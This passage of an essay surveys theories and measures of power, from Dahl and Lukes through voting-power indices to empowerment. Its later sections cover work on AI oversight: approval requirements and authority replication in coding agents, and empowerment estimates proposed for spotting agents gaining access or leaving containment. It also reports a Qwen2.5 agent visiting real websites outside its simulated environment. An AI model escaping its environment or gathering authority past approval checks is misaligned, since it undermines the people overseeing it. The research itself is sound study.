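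Bachrach and Baratz replied in *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited* (1975) that, in a reasonably stable society, power belongs mainly to those who shape or reinforce its norms and procedures, rather than to those who make decisions or set agendas. That may be true, but Debnam's distinction still matters. If a chairman strikes items off the agenda, we can ask what would happen under a different chairman. We can also ask what would happen in Springdale without the tradition of unanimity, but the answer would measure the tradition's influence without showing that any agent was responsible for it.

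People also adjust to what they expect others to do. If a president sends Congress only the bills he thinks it will accept, all of them may pass, but Bachrach and Baratz note that this doesn't show he has power over Congress. Congress may instead be influencing him, because he avoids proposing bills it would reject, and this influence won't show up in the votes. To detect it, we would have to change Congress's policy on which bills to reject, not just one vote, and see whether the president's proposals changed too.

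Bachrach and Baratz also care about why B complies. In one of their examples, an armed sentry tells a man in uniform to halt or be shot, and the man halts. If he does so out of fear, the sentry has exercised power. If he is a soldier who halts because he believes in obeying sentries, they call it authority, and the gun was irrelevant. Dahl's formula gives the sentry the same high score in both cases, even though only the soldier would still stop if the sentry had no gun. In another example, a man who wants to die ignores the order so that the sentry will shoot him. They hold that the victim has the power here, which makes sense if we ask whose goal the shot served.

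### Shaping what people want

Both approaches identify power only where somebody has a grievance, even if it is hidden. Lukes thinks this misses power's most effective use, which is to shape people's beliefs and desires so that no grievance arises. He mentions control of information, the mass media and upbringing as everyday ways to do this. On his definition, A exercises power over B when A affects B in a way that goes against B's interests. Those interests include B's "real interests", which B may not recognise but would choose if free of A's power.

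Suppose a company wants to expand its factory and has owned the only local newspaper for thirty years. Only 20% of residents oppose the plan, but 60% would have opposed it if the paper had been independent. The company easily wins the vote, and nobody feels defeated. If we count wanting something as a response, as Lukes does, then by Dahl's formula the company's influence over residents' opposition is 40 percentage points. But a researcher can observe only the 20%, because the 60% is counterfactual.

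Nelson Polsby, whose objection Lukes quotes, argued that infinitely many things fail to happen in any town, and that outsiders shouldn't decide which of them matter if the residents don't care. Raymond Wolfinger added that when a theory predicts a protest and nobody protests, either power prevented it or the theory is wrong, and we can't tell which. Lukes replies that power may be present even when it is hard to detect, and that evidence of it is sometimes available.

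Lukes's main example is Matthew Crenson's study of air pollution in Gary and East Chicago, neighbouring cities in Indiana with similar populations and equally dirty air. East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949, while Gary waited until 1962. Lukes reports Crenson's explanation that a single company, US Steel, dominated Gary, which also had a strong party organisation, whereas East Chicago had several steel companies. East Chicago gives some idea of what Gary might have done without a dominant company, but the comparison doesn't separate the company's effect from the party's. It is also better evidence of what people did than of what they wanted, since residents of Gary may have wanted clean air but given up hope of getting it.

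Appeals to real interests are open to abuse, because a tyrant can claim to be giving people what they would want if they knew better. Lukes recognises this and insists that B, not A, must identify B's interests, by choosing independently of A's power. But even without the factory's newspaper, parents, teachers and some other newspaper would have influenced the residents, so there may be no uninfluenced preferences to discover. It seems better to compare two specified situations, such as the town with the company's newspaper and the town with an independent one, without claiming that either reveals what residents really want. Measuring influence requires only that comparison, including when AI advice changes people's choices. But claiming that the newspaper harmed residents requires something closer to Lukes's account of interests.

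Lukes is undecided about whether rational persuasion is a form of power. If an engineer shows residents that a new chimney is safe, she changes their minds, but they accept her reasons freely. Her persuasion still counts in a measure of influence. One could then ask whether she would have persuaded them just as easily if the chimney had been dangerous.

### Power as a capacity

The philosopher Peter Morriss argued that power is a capacity, and that people make two mistakes about it. The *exercise fallacy* equates power with the events in which someone uses it, which is like confusing a car's top speed with its current speed. The *vehicle fallacy* equates power with the resources that make it possible, which is like confusing the car's top speed with its engine.

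The studies of who won city decisions are open to the first charge, because they estimate power only from the occasions when someone used it. Lukes contrasts them with the sociologist C. Wright Mills, who thought that whether the American elite made a given decision mattered less than their being in a position to make it. Dahl's formula avoids this error because it can count a threat that would raise the student's chance of reading the book by 98 percentage points, even if Dahl never makes the threat.

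Bachrach and Baratz warn against confusing the instruments of power with power itself. They suggest that the United States may have made this mistake between 1944 and 1949, when it supplied large amounts of arms to Chiang Kai-shek's government, which went on to lose the Chinese civil war. Resources are still useful evidence of power, and much easier to count than capacities, but how much power they give depends on what other people value and how they respond.

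Morriss also distinguished what someone can do in general from what they can do in their actual circumstances. A strong swimmer in a desert has the general ability to swim but no opportunity. For a forecast, we usually need to know what an agent can do in the circumstances it is likely to face.

Capacities are also hard to add up. Bachrach and Baratz observe that a president who trades government jobs for votes in Congress has fewer jobs left to trade. Suppose he has one judgeship to offer, and any of five senators would change their vote to get it. He could change any one of the five votes, but only one. Adding up his power over each senator would therefore greatly overstate his power over the group.

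### Power to and power over

Someone who can swim across a river has the power *to* cross it, while a manager who can make her staff work on Sunday has power *over* them. Who Rules America's *Studying Power* calls power over others "distributive power" and cites Max Weber, who defined power as the chance of getting one's way in a social action even against resistance.

Other theorists define power in terms of cooperation. According to Lukes, the sociologist Talcott Parsons tied power to authority and the pursuit of collective goals, and the philosopher Hannah Arendt thought it belonged only to groups whose members act together. Lukes objects that both definitions hide the conflicts that make power worth studying. He would say that people who affect one another without a conflict of interests have influence but not power.

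More recent writers have questioned the contrast between power to and power over. Pamela Pansardi argues that they aren't separate concepts in the case of social power, because what one person can achieve depends on relations with others. Arash Abizadeh treats the power to bring about outcomes as basic and denies that all social power is power over someone. People often get things done with others' help, as the neighbours do with the piano, without being able to make each other do anything.

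Abizadeh's approach seems more suitable for comparing influence over the future, because it starts from outcomes and can still include power over people as one way of producing them. A measure limited to power over people would miss a company that changed the climate without giving anyone an order. It would also tend to treat one side's gain in power as another's loss, although everyone's power can increase at once, as when a town builds a bridge that lets everyone cross a river.

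### Power and luck

Some people regularly get what they want without doing anything. Brian Barry defined an agent's *luck* as the probability of getting what it wants without trying, and its *decisiveness* as how much trying raises that probability (reported in Lukes and Haglund, *Power and Luck*, 2005).

Suppose Ann wants her town to keep its library, as nearly everyone else does, while Ben wants a skate park that few people care about:

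| | Chance of success without trying (luck) | Chance of success with a campaign | Difference (decisiveness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 95% | 96% | 1 point |
| Ben | 10% | 40% | 30 points |

Ann is far more likely to get what she wants, but Ben's efforts make thirty times as much difference. Barry's notion of *power* concerns how much opposition an agent could overcome, so it depends on more than this one case. To assess Ann's power, we would have to ask whether she could save the library if the town wanted to close it. Keith Dowding builds this into his definition, which is based on how likely someone who acts is to get what they want across all the preferences that other people might have. On his view, a change in what others want can alter Ann's luck and decisiveness but not her power. A similar problem arises in statistical estimates of political influence, because a group whose views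 match government policy may simply agree with whoever decides it.

Dowding also thinks that some groups are *systematically* lucky because of how society works. His main example is capitalists. Governments that have to win the next election avoid threatening business, so capitalists often get what they want without intervening. By his test, if they can't respond when someone challenges their interests, they were lucky but not powerful.

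Lukes and Haglund object that capitalists constrain governments just by carrying on their business, even without intending to, because politicians' chances of re-election depend heavily on how firms behave. They add that capitalists have less power in some countries than in others because of past political choices, as a comparison with Scandinavia suggests. They also argue that calling capitalists' position "luck" discourages people from asking how it came about.

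We can better distinguish luck from influence by considering capitalists' policies as well as their actions. Suppose firms would keep investing as before whatever the government did. If politicians would still leave them alone, the firms are only lucky. But if politicians would then feel free to tax them more, the firms' ordinary readiness to cut investment already influences the government, even though no firm has threatened anyone. Congress likewise influences the president who proposes only what it will accept. Whether the firms also have control depends on whether their policy is directed at keeping taxes low.

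Dowding warns against assuming that somebody must be keeping a powerless group powerless, because its members may simply find it hard to organise. Lukes and Haglund reply that other people may have made organising hard. They point out that American companies face only mild penalties for breaking the law when workers try to form a union. Both points are fair, so researchers have to investigate the cause of a group's powerlessness case by case.

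### Domination

Philip Pettit's account of *domination* covers power that someone may never use. Roughly, A dominates B if A can interfere in B's choices at will and nothing forces A to take B's interests into account. His standard example is a slave with a kindly master. The master may never give an unwelcome order, but the slave can do as he likes only because the master lets him. A judge can also interfere drastically in someone's life, but she doesn't dominate them, because she has to follow the law and a higher court can overrule her.

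Critics, including Ian Carter, think the probability of interference is what matters. If the master is almost certain never to interfere, his expected influence over the slave's day is close to zero. Pettit would answer that the slave is still unfree, because he depends on the master's goodwill. For comparing agents, both the probability of interference and the master's unused power seem worth measuring. We can use the probability to predict what will happen while the master's goals stay the same, and his unused power to work out what could happen if they changed or a crueller heir took over.

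The definition needs some limit. Ten neighbours could overpower almost anybody if they agreed to. If every possible alliance counted as an agent with the power to interfere, everyone would be dominated all the time. One way to avoid this is to count only groups that are already organised or could easily become so.

### What a measure has to do

These debates place several requirements on a measure of power or influence. No single number is likely to meet them all.

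- It should compare what happens under different interventions, so that a chameleon gets no credit for guessing the result. It also has to say what counts as not acting, since refusing to act can be a use of power. Lukes and Haglund give the example of the United States declining to ratify the Kyoto agreement on climate change.
- Whoever uses it must name the events and the people affected, and explain why these are comparable across agents.
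- It should cover the setting of agendas and the shaping of preferences as well as final decisions, with some evidence for what people would otherwise have proposed or wanted.
- An agent's policy can influence others who anticipate it, so looking only at the agent's actions isn't enough.
- Resources, capacities and the use of those capacities need separate entries. Capacities that an agent can't use together shouldn't be added together.
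- Getting what one wants must not count as power by itself. One way to ensure this is to vary what other people want, as some voting measures do by considering every way the others might vote.
- It needs a rule for dividing credit when several agents each make no difference separately, or when each is indispensable.
- It should record unused power, and whether anyone could stop the agent from using it.

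## Measuring power by how often a choice is decisive

On the committee of three, no project passes without A, because B and C have only 50 votes between them and a project needs 51. A has 50 votes and needs one more, which either B or C can supply. B's other 48 votes never change the outcome, so B has no more power than C.

A choice is *decisive* if changing it would change the outcome while everyone else's choices stayed the same. The table shows which members' votes are decisive for each way the committee can divide.

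| Members in favour | Votes in favour | Result | Decisive members |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 100 | Passes | A |
| A, B | 99 | Passes | A, B |
| A, C | 51 | Passes | A, C |
| B, C | 50 | Fails | A |
| A | 50 | Fails | B, C |
| B | 49 | Fails | A |
| C | 1 | Fails | A |
| None | 0 | Fails | None |

A *winning coalition* is a set of members who can pass a project together. This committee has three: A with B, A with C, and all three members.

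### The Penrose measure

In 1946 Lionel Penrose proposed measuring a voter's power by how likely its vote is to be decisive. He assumed that everyone votes independently, as if each tossed a fair coin, which makes the eight rows of the table equally likely. A is decisive in six of them, so its *Penrose measure* is 3/4. B and C are each decisive in two, so theirs is 1/4.

Felsenthal and Machover explain in *A Priori Voting Power* (2003) that Penrose began with how often voters get their way. A votes with the winning side in seven of the eight rows, and B and C each do so in five. But a voter whose vote never mattered would still be on the winning side half the time by luck. Penrose's formula corrects for this by doubling the success rate and subtracting 1, which gives 2 × 7/8 − 1 = 3/4 for A and 2 × 5/8 − 1 = 1/4 for B and C.

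The Penrose measure is also Dahl's formula applied to a vote. A project has a 3/4 chance of passing if A supports it and no chance if A opposes it, and the difference, 3/4, is A's Penrose measure. *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power* (Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx, 2002) defines voting power as such a difference, with the other votes held constant.

Felsenthal and Machover also describe the measure as a price. Suppose you will gain £1 million if a project passes and lose £1 million if it fails, and you know nothing about the members' opinions. Casting A's votes for the project would be worth up to £750,000 to you, while casting either B's 49 votes or C's one vote would be worth up to £250,000.

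A small change in the votes can greatly change the members' power. If A gave C a single vote, A, B and C would hold 49, 49 and 2. Any two of them could then pass a project, and each would have a Penrose measure of 1/2. But if B's votes fell from 49 to 2 and the other 47 went unused, no member's power would change.

From 1958 to 1972, Germany, France and Italy each had four votes in the Council of Ministers of what is now the European Union, Belgium and the Netherlands each had two, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal needed 12 votes to pass. Luxembourg could have been decisive only if the other countries had cast exactly 11 votes in favour, which was impossible because each of them had an even number of votes. Its Penrose measure was therefore zero, compared with 3/16 for Belgium, which had only one more vote.

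### The Banzhaf index

Penrose's work went largely unnoticed, and several people later reinvented parts of it, including John Banzhaf, an American lawyer. Banzhaf took up the subject in the 1960s, when the Supreme Court was requiring states to give citizens' votes equal worth. He wanted to compare one voter's power with another's, so the *normalised Banzhaf index* divides each voter's Penrose measure by the total for all voters. On the committee the total is 5/4, which is more than 1 because two members are sometimes decisive at once. The shares are therefore 3/5 for A and 1/5 each for B and C.

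These shares are useful for comparing members under one voting rule, but they can mislead when the rule or the membership changes. When Spain and Portugal joined the European Community in 1986, all ten existing members lost power on the Penrose measure, but Ireland's Banzhaf share rose because Ireland lost much less power than most of the others. Similarly, in a committee of three equal members, each has a Banzhaf share of 1/3 under both majority rule and unanimity, but the Penrose measure is 1/2 under majority rule and only 1/4 under unanimity.

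### The Shapley–Shubik index

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a different index in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954). In their model, members join the supporters of a project one at a time, and the member whose votes first bring the total up to the required number is *pivotal*. A member's index is the fraction of all possible orders in which it is pivotal. The procedure in LibreTexts' *Calculating Power* starts by listing every order and finding the pivotal member in each.

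| Order of joining | Running total | Pivotal member |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 50, 99, 100 | B |
| A, C, B | 50, 51, 100 | C |
| B, A, C | 49, 99, 100 | A |
| B, C, A | 49, 50, 100 | A |
| C, A, B | 1, 51, 100 | A |
| C, B, A | 1, 50, 100 | A |

A is pivotal in four of the six orders, while B and C are pivotal in one each. The *Shapley–Shubik index* is therefore 2/3 for A and 1/6 each for B and C. The values always add up to 1 because every order has exactly one pivotal member.

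This index gives A slightly more than its Banzhaf share of 3/5. A result by Philip Straffin, which *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (2015) reports, helps to explain what separates the two approaches. The Banzhaf approach fits voters who decide independently, whereas the Shapley–Shubik index fits voters who all have the same probability p of voting yes, when nobody knows what p is. On the committee, A is decisive unless B and C both vote no, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)². B is decisive if A votes yes and C votes no, which has probability p(1 − p). Setting p to 1/2 gives Penrose's 3/4 and 1/4. Averaging over every value of p from 0 to 1 instead gives

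- A: ∫ (2p − p²) dp = 1 − 1/3 = 2/3
- B: ∫ (p − p²) dp = 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6

and C's figure is the same as B's. So the Shapley–Shubik index can also measure influence, on the assumption that some projects are more popular than others with everyone. In their history of the subject, Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, object that this amounts to treating the voters as identical clones. That is a fair complaint, but treating them as independent coins is a strong assumption too.

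### Influence or a share of the prize

Shapley and Shubik instead thought of power as a player's expected share of a prize. Their index comes from the theory of games in which players make binding agreements and divide the winnings. Suppose that passing a project brings in £600,000, which its supporters share as they agreed beforehand. On this view, A's expected share is £400,000, and B's and C's are £100,000 each. Felsenthal and Machover call this kind of power *P-power*, and influence over whether a proposal passes *I-power*.

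The sociologist James Coleman thought that voting over a prize was unusual. He allowed that a party convention might fit, because a winning candidate can reward the delegations that backed him. But a group usually votes on whether to do something, and its members can't divide up the consequences as they like. If a town votes to close a road, the closure affects everyone who drives on it, including those who voted against it. P-power also makes little sense with a secret ballot, because nobody can check whether the others kept to the agreement.

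Felsenthal and Machover suspect that P-power can't be given a consistent mathematical form. Shapley justified his method by listing conditions that any reasonable theory of bargaining should meet and proving that only his method meets them. But there is no convincing general theory of how three or more players bargain, and other conditions may be just as reasonable. Felsenthal and Machover also cite Dennis Leech's study of companies with a few large shareholders and a great many small ones, in which the Banzhaf index matched experts' judgements of the large shareholders' power much better than the Shapley–Shubik index did.

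I-power is usually more relevant to questions about control of the future, because a war or a change in the climate affects people whether or not they were on the winning side. P-power seems better suited to questions such as who will get the profits from a new industry.

### Preventing and initiating action

Someone who can stop every project can't necessarily get one approved, so Coleman measured these two powers separately. A member's *power to prevent action* is the probability that its vote is decisive, given that the project passes. Its *power to initiate action* is the probability that its vote is decisive, given that the project fails.

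On the committee, projects pass in three of the eight rows, and A could have stopped all of them. They fail in five, and A could have rescued three. The full results are:

| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to prevent action | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Power to initiate action | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Penrose measure | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The Penrose measure is the harmonic mean of Coleman's two measures. For A, this is 2 / (1 + 5/3) = 3/4. (The figures for initiating action match the Banzhaf shares only by coincidence.)

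Coleman also measured the *power of a collectivity to act*, which is the probability that a proposal passes when everyone votes at random. *Voting in the European Union* gives it as ω/2^N, where ω is the number of winning coalitions and N the number of voters. For the committee, it is 3/8. If three equal members all had to agree, it would fall to 1/8, and each member would have complete power to prevent action but a power of only 1/7 to initiate it. Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, connects a low power to act with the difficulty of restraining public nuisances such as water pollution. A factory owner who wants to keep polluting may need only the power to prevent action, while his neighbours need the power to initiate it.

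### One vote among a million

Nobody can list every way a million people might vote, but there is a good approximation for the Penrose measure. Suppose that n people vote by tossing coins, and that n is odd. One person's vote is decisive if the other n − 1 people split evenly. If we write n − 1 as 2m, there are 2^(2m) ways for the others to vote, and (2m)! / (m!)² of them are ties. Stirling's approximation for large factorials, k! ≈ √(2πk) (k/e)^k, then gives

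P(decisive) = (2m)! / [(m!)² 2^(2m)] ≈ 1/√(πm) ≈ √(2/(πn))

With 101 voters, the approximation is 7.9% and the exact answer is 8.0%. With a million voters, the probability is about 0.0008, or 1 in 1,250. This is much higher than one in a million because so many coin tosses almost always come out close to even. Quadrupling the number of voters only halves each person's chance of being decisive.

Penrose and Banzhaf drew practical conclusions from this square root. In the Electoral College, which chooses the American president, each state's number of votes depends roughly on its population, and the candidate who wins the state normally gets them all. Suppose one state has four times as many voters as another and four times as many electoral votes. Each voter in the larger state is half as likely to decide the state's result, but that result counts for about four times as much, so each has about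 twice the power of a voter in the smaller state. Banzhaf concluded that the system gives the citizens of large states too much power. To avoid a similar imbalance in a world assembly, Penrose wanted votes to be proportional to the square root of population. A nation of 400 million people would then have only ten times as many votes as a nation of 4 million.

### When votes move together

A recession or a scandal can change many people's minds in the same direction, so real voters don't behave like independent coin tosses. Gelman and colleagues point out that if a million people voted by independent coin tosses, the winning margin would typically be about a tenth of a percentage point. Large elections usually have much wider margins.

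In *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004) tested the assumption on state results in American presidential elections from 1960 to 2000. If it were right, percentage margins would shrink in proportion to n^−0.5 as the number of voters, n, grew, but the best fit was n^−0.16. They found only a weak relation between size and closeness in elections to state legislatures and Congress, and in European national elections. From all this evidence, they estimate that a person's chance of being decisive falls roughly as n^−0.9, which is close to 1/n. By that estimate, each voter in the state with four times the population has only about 15% more power, rather than twice as much.

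To show that shared swings explain the failure, Gelman and colleagues removed them from the presidential data. They adjusted each year's results to a national tie and then assigned congressional districts to states at random. The margins then shrank as n^−0.494, very close to the n^−0.5 that the coin-toss model predicts.

Dropping the coin-toss assumption also changes the chance that any one vote is decisive. It is roughly the probability density of the vote share at 50%, divided by the number of votes. Suppose forecasters expect a candidate to win 52% of a million votes, with a standard error of 3 percentage points. A single vote then has about a 1 in 94,000 chance of being decisive, 75 times smaller than the coin-toss figure.

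Felsenthal and Machover say that the measures describe the power a rule gives each voter, before anyone takes account of opinions, alliances or diplomatic skill. This is their general answer to the criticism that the measures ignore how people really behave. They compare equality of voting power to equality before the law, which doesn't promise everyone the same success. In their view, people who design a constitution need to know what its rules alone provide, so they should treat every combination of votes as equally likely. Coleman similarly said that his analysis of rules was no basis for predicting behaviour, though it could be a useful input to predictions.

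Gelman and colleagues accept that a voting system shouldn't depend on passing political circumstances. They don't want Utah to get extra electoral votes because its elections are rarely close, for example. But they argue that treating all voters equally doesn't require treating all combinations of votes as equally likely. Models in which votes are correlated can treat every voter alike and produce a square-root rule, a 1/n rule or something in between. This seems right, because a constitution designed on the assumption that large electorates nearly always split evenly would give the citizens of large states too little weight.

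The measures do better in settings closer to the theory. *Standard Voting Power Indices Work* reports a laboratory experiment in which people with different blocks of votes bargained in online chat rooms. Two standard indices reflected the participants' power, while other indices and proportions of the votes didn't. The experiment was designed to exclude most outside political influences, so it supports the two indices as measures of bargaining strength but doesn't show that they work for elections.

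Felsenthal and Machover add that the coin-toss assumption is the best available for long-term estimates, because nobody knows which issues will arise or who will agree with whom. This is reasonable for a small council with changing alliances. It is less convincing for a large electorate, because many voters may shift in the same direction even if we can't predict which direction. The probabilities used to forecast influence should therefore include whatever we know about how people's choices are correlated.

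### Authority in systems of AI agents

Being decisive also matters outside elections, for instance when an AI assistant needs a person's approval to delete a file. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) analyses such systems by looking for *minimal sufficient coalitions*, which are groups that can bring about an outcome but could not if any member left. On the committee, the minimal coalitions for passing a project are A with B and A with C. All three members together can also pass it, but that coalition is not minimal because either B or C could leave.

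In their introductory example, a bank wants to compensate a client. If a case handler can make the payment alone, the minimal coalition has one member. If a reviewer must also approve the payment, the minimal coalition has two. Requiring approval doesn't change what the bank can do, but it reduces the case handler's power to act alone.

Chen and colleagues drew up a list of 599 outcomes, such as reading a file of credentials, and examined 13 configurations of three coding tools: Codex, OpenCode and Gemini CLI. They calculated the fraction of outcomes that each system could bring about and the average size of the smallest coalition for those outcomes. They also gave each party a score. For each outcome, it gets 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal coalition that includes it, or 0 if there is none, and its score is the average over the whole list. Some of their results were:

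| Configuration | Outcomes within reach | Average number of parties who must act | Main assistant's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, asking for approval | 597 | 1.467 | 0.764 |
| Codex, full access | 599 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, building | 537 | 1.000 | 0.896 |
| OpenCode, planning | 537 | 1.000 | 0.896 |
| Gemini CLI, default | 552 | 1.857 | 0.527 |
| Gemini CLI, default with AI reviewer | 552 | 2.837 | 0.338 |

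Giving Codex full access barely changed what the system as a whole could do, but it increased what the assistant could do alone. When Codex had to ask for approval, the assistant could bring about 318 outcomes alone and another 279 only with the user. With full access, it could bring about all 599 alone. OpenCode's planning and building modes allowed the same outcomes. Planning mode restricts the usual file-editing tool but still lets the assistant run commands that can change files.

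The scores measure what each party can do, so they needn't add up to 1. Suppose that any of a thousand copies of an assistant could delete a file alone. Each copy scores 1 for that outcome, whereas its Shapley–Shubik share would be 1/1000. The higher figure is more useful to someone worried about losing the file, because one badly behaved copy could delete it. Chen and colleagues call this kind of duplicated power *authority replication*, and contrast it with *authority separation*, in which an added agent has to take part before anything happens. When a Codex assistant creates further assistants with the same permissions, each has the same score as the original, and the original's score doesn't fall.

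The score can miss differences that the voting measures detect. If the only outcome on the list is that the committee passes a project, A, B and C all score 1/2, even though A has a veto, because each belongs to a minimal coalition of two. If the list also includes blocking a project, which A can do alone but B and C can do only together, A's score rises to 3/4 and the others stay at 1/2. Whoever draws up the list therefore has to decide whether to include the power to prevent things.

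Chen and colleagues give all 599 outcomes equal weight, regardless of how much harm each could do, and they measure what is possible rather than what is likely. They also count a reviewer as a separate party no matter how carefully it checks requests, although they note that people approve most of the requests they see. In Codex's approval mode, for example, the user's score is 0.233 whether she reads every request or clicks "yes" without looking.

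## Measuring power by the outcomes and goals within reach

The voting measures suit a choice with two possible results. Most agents that could matter to the future can bring about many more, and they act in a series of steps. Computer scientists have therefore tried to measure how many different outcomes an agent could produce, or how well it could achieve whatever goals it might have.

### Empowerment

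In 2005 the computer scientists Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined an agent's *empowerment* as the most information, in bits, that its actions can carry into its later observations:

empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

Here A is the agent's action or sequence of actions, S is what its sensors register a fixed number of steps later, I is mutual information, and p(a) is the probability distribution over A. Engineers use the same formula for the capacity of a telephone line. When the formula is applied to an agent, the agent is the sender, its later self is the receiver, and the world is the line.

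Taking the maximum makes this a measure of power rather than of the influence an agent exerts. A robot that always turns left sends no information, because its action is fully predictable, but its empowerment is the same as it would be without this habit. The introductory survey *Empowerment* (2013) stresses that the measure covers only what an agent could do, and that an agent wouldn't normally choose its actions with the probabilities that reach the maximum.

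Suppose a robot on a tiled floor can move one tile north, south, east or west, or stay where it is, and its sensors register its position. The robot's actions completely determine its final position, so the mutual information between the two equals the entropy of that position. This entropy is largest when every reachable tile is equally likely, which gives log₂ N for N reachable tiles.

| Starting point | Tiles reachable in one step | Empowerment (bits) | Tiles reachable in two steps | Empowerment (bits) |
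|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 5 | 2.32 | 13 | 3.70 |
| Corner of a room | 3 | 1.58 | 6 | 2.58 |
| End of a narrow corridor | 2 | 1.00 | 3 | 1.58 |
| Walled in | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives the same benchmarks of zero bits for an agent whose actions do nothing and log₂ N bits for one with perfect control over N distinguishable states.

On the committee of three, chance does play a part. Suppose the other members vote by tossing coins, and each member observes only whether the project passes. As before, the project has a 3/4 chance of passing if A votes for it and none if A votes against. When A votes in favour with probability p, the information is

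I = H(3p/4) − p × H(3/4)

where H(x) is the entropy of an event with probability x. This is largest when p is about 0.43, and A's empowerment is then about 0.56 bits. For B, the project passes with probability 1/2 if it votes in favour and 1/4 if it votes against, which gives about 0.05 bits. C's figures are the same. Mr Jones's sprinkler, which also changed a probability by 25 percentage points, carried about 0.05 bits too.

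A's Penrose measure is three times B's, but A's empowerment is more than eleven times B's because, for small effects, information grows roughly with the square of the change in probability. A committee member who used the committee's decisions to send coded messages would need about two projects per bit with A's votes and about twenty with B's. But someone who wants a project to pass should pay three times as much for A's votes as for B's, so empowerment, which is measured in bits, is a poor guide to the value of influence over an outcome.

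### Sensors and horizons

If the committee publishes minutes that list how each member voted, and the members observe the minutes, each of them controls one entry completely. All three then have an empowerment of exactly 1 bit, and A's advantage disappears, even though nothing about the committee has changed except what its members observe.

This dependence on sensors is deliberate. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) gives the example of a robot that can push a box but can't sense where it is, and so can't perceive the effect of pushing it. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), the sensor determines which parts of the future the agent seeks to control. That makes sense for a robot choosing its next move, but it would be a strange way to compare agents' influence over a shared world. A factory that never tested the river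 downstream would have no empowerment over it, however much waste it discharged. For comparisons, it seems better to choose the variables first and use the same ones for every agent.

Which agent has more power can also depend on the number of steps. Suppose one robot is in the middle of a closed room of nine tiles and another is at the end of a long corridor. After one step, the first has 2.32 bits and the second has 1. But the first can never reach more than nine tiles, or 3.17 bits. After nine steps, the second can reach ten tiles, or 3.32 bits, and more steps would raise that further.

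Calculating power over a long horizon takes a lot of computation. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) points out that each extra step multiplies the number of action sequences by the number of available actions. The robot on the open floor has nearly 10 million possible ten-step sequences, although they lead to only 221 different tiles. Calculating a government's power exactly over fifty years is infeasible.

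### Variety that nobody wants

Empowerment counts every distinguishable outcome equally, whether or not anyone cares about the difference. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) show how badly this can go wrong in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*. In their example, a person has one of four goals and three steps to reach it, and a robot decides what her actions can affect. The robot can either let her reach any of the four goals, or block all four and give her seven switches that do nothing she cares about.

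With the board, she can flip one switch or none at each step, giving 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. If the robot helps her instead, she can reach one of four goals at any of three steps, or reach none, giving 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. A robot maximising her empowerment would therefore give her the board, and she would never get anything she wanted. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, did their mathematical derivations, but anyone can check this case by hand.

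Empowerment can avoid this problem if the sensor registers only which goal she reaches. The board would then score zero, and the helpful robot would score log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. But someone would first have to decide which differences matter, and much of empowerment's appeal was that it didn't require that choice.

How much an outcome reveals about a person's goal is also an inadequate measure of their power. Suppose a drinks machine has a button for tea and a button for coffee, and each works 90% of the time and otherwise dispenses nothing. Seeing what comes out tells an observer 0.9 bits about what the customer wanted. If someone swaps the wires, the observer learns just as much, but the customer never gets the right drink. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that someone who can reliably attain each of many goals must have at least a certain amount of empowerment, but that having this much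 empowerment doesn't guarantee being able to attain the goals.

Empowerment and the information that outcomes give about goals can also favor different states in environments that weren't contrived to separate them. In a simulation of 1,000 random environments with 50 states each, where every outcome was somebody's possible goal, the same state scored highest on both measures in only 57.8% of the environments.

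### Estimates for language-model agents

In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) estimated a version of empowerment for AI agents that read and write text. Because many sentences can describe the same situation, their method converts text into lists of numbers that are close together when the descriptions are similar. It then trains small networks to estimate how much knowing an action helps to predict what the agent will observe a random number of steps later.

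*Effective empowerment* measures the influence an agent has through the actions it tends to take, not the maximum it could have. A model that could do a great deal but keeps repeating itself will therefore score low. In two games where the correct values could be calculated directly, the estimates ranked situations in nearly the same order as those values (rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94). When a model was prevented from reasoning step by step before acting, its score fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01 in a grid game and from 0.29 to 0.09 in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle.

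They then tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5, all old models by now, on imitation websites. Models with higher effective empowerment also performed better in three of four kinds of task. The exception was shopping, where the two were unrelated, perhaps because the hard part was reasoning about prices, not getting around the site. In a separate test of customer service for an airline, the scores of three sizes of Qwen2.5 rose with size, from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74, and so did their performance. But in customer service for a shop, where all three nearly always failed, scores fell with size. The smaller models kept inventing invalid commands, and the great variety of error messages these produced raised their scores without being of any use, as in the switchboard example.

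Qwen2.5 also scored surprisingly high on tasks set on an imitation of Reddit, because it visited real websites in 40% of its attempts. Song and colleagues treat this as inflating its score, which is fair if the score is meant to predict success at the task. But if the concern is that agents might leave the environment meant to contain them, the high score might be appropriate.

Another of their experiments supports that use. They hid a username and password on a website and gave GPT-4o tasks that required logging in, which it managed in 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid login details scored 0.268 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.094. (True mutual information can't be negative, so the minus sign comes from the approximation.) An estimate like this could help detect when an agent gains access to something important, without anyone listing such moments in advance. But Song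 and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate doesn't capture influence through other agents' beliefs and decisions, and much of human power works that way.

### Attainable-goal power

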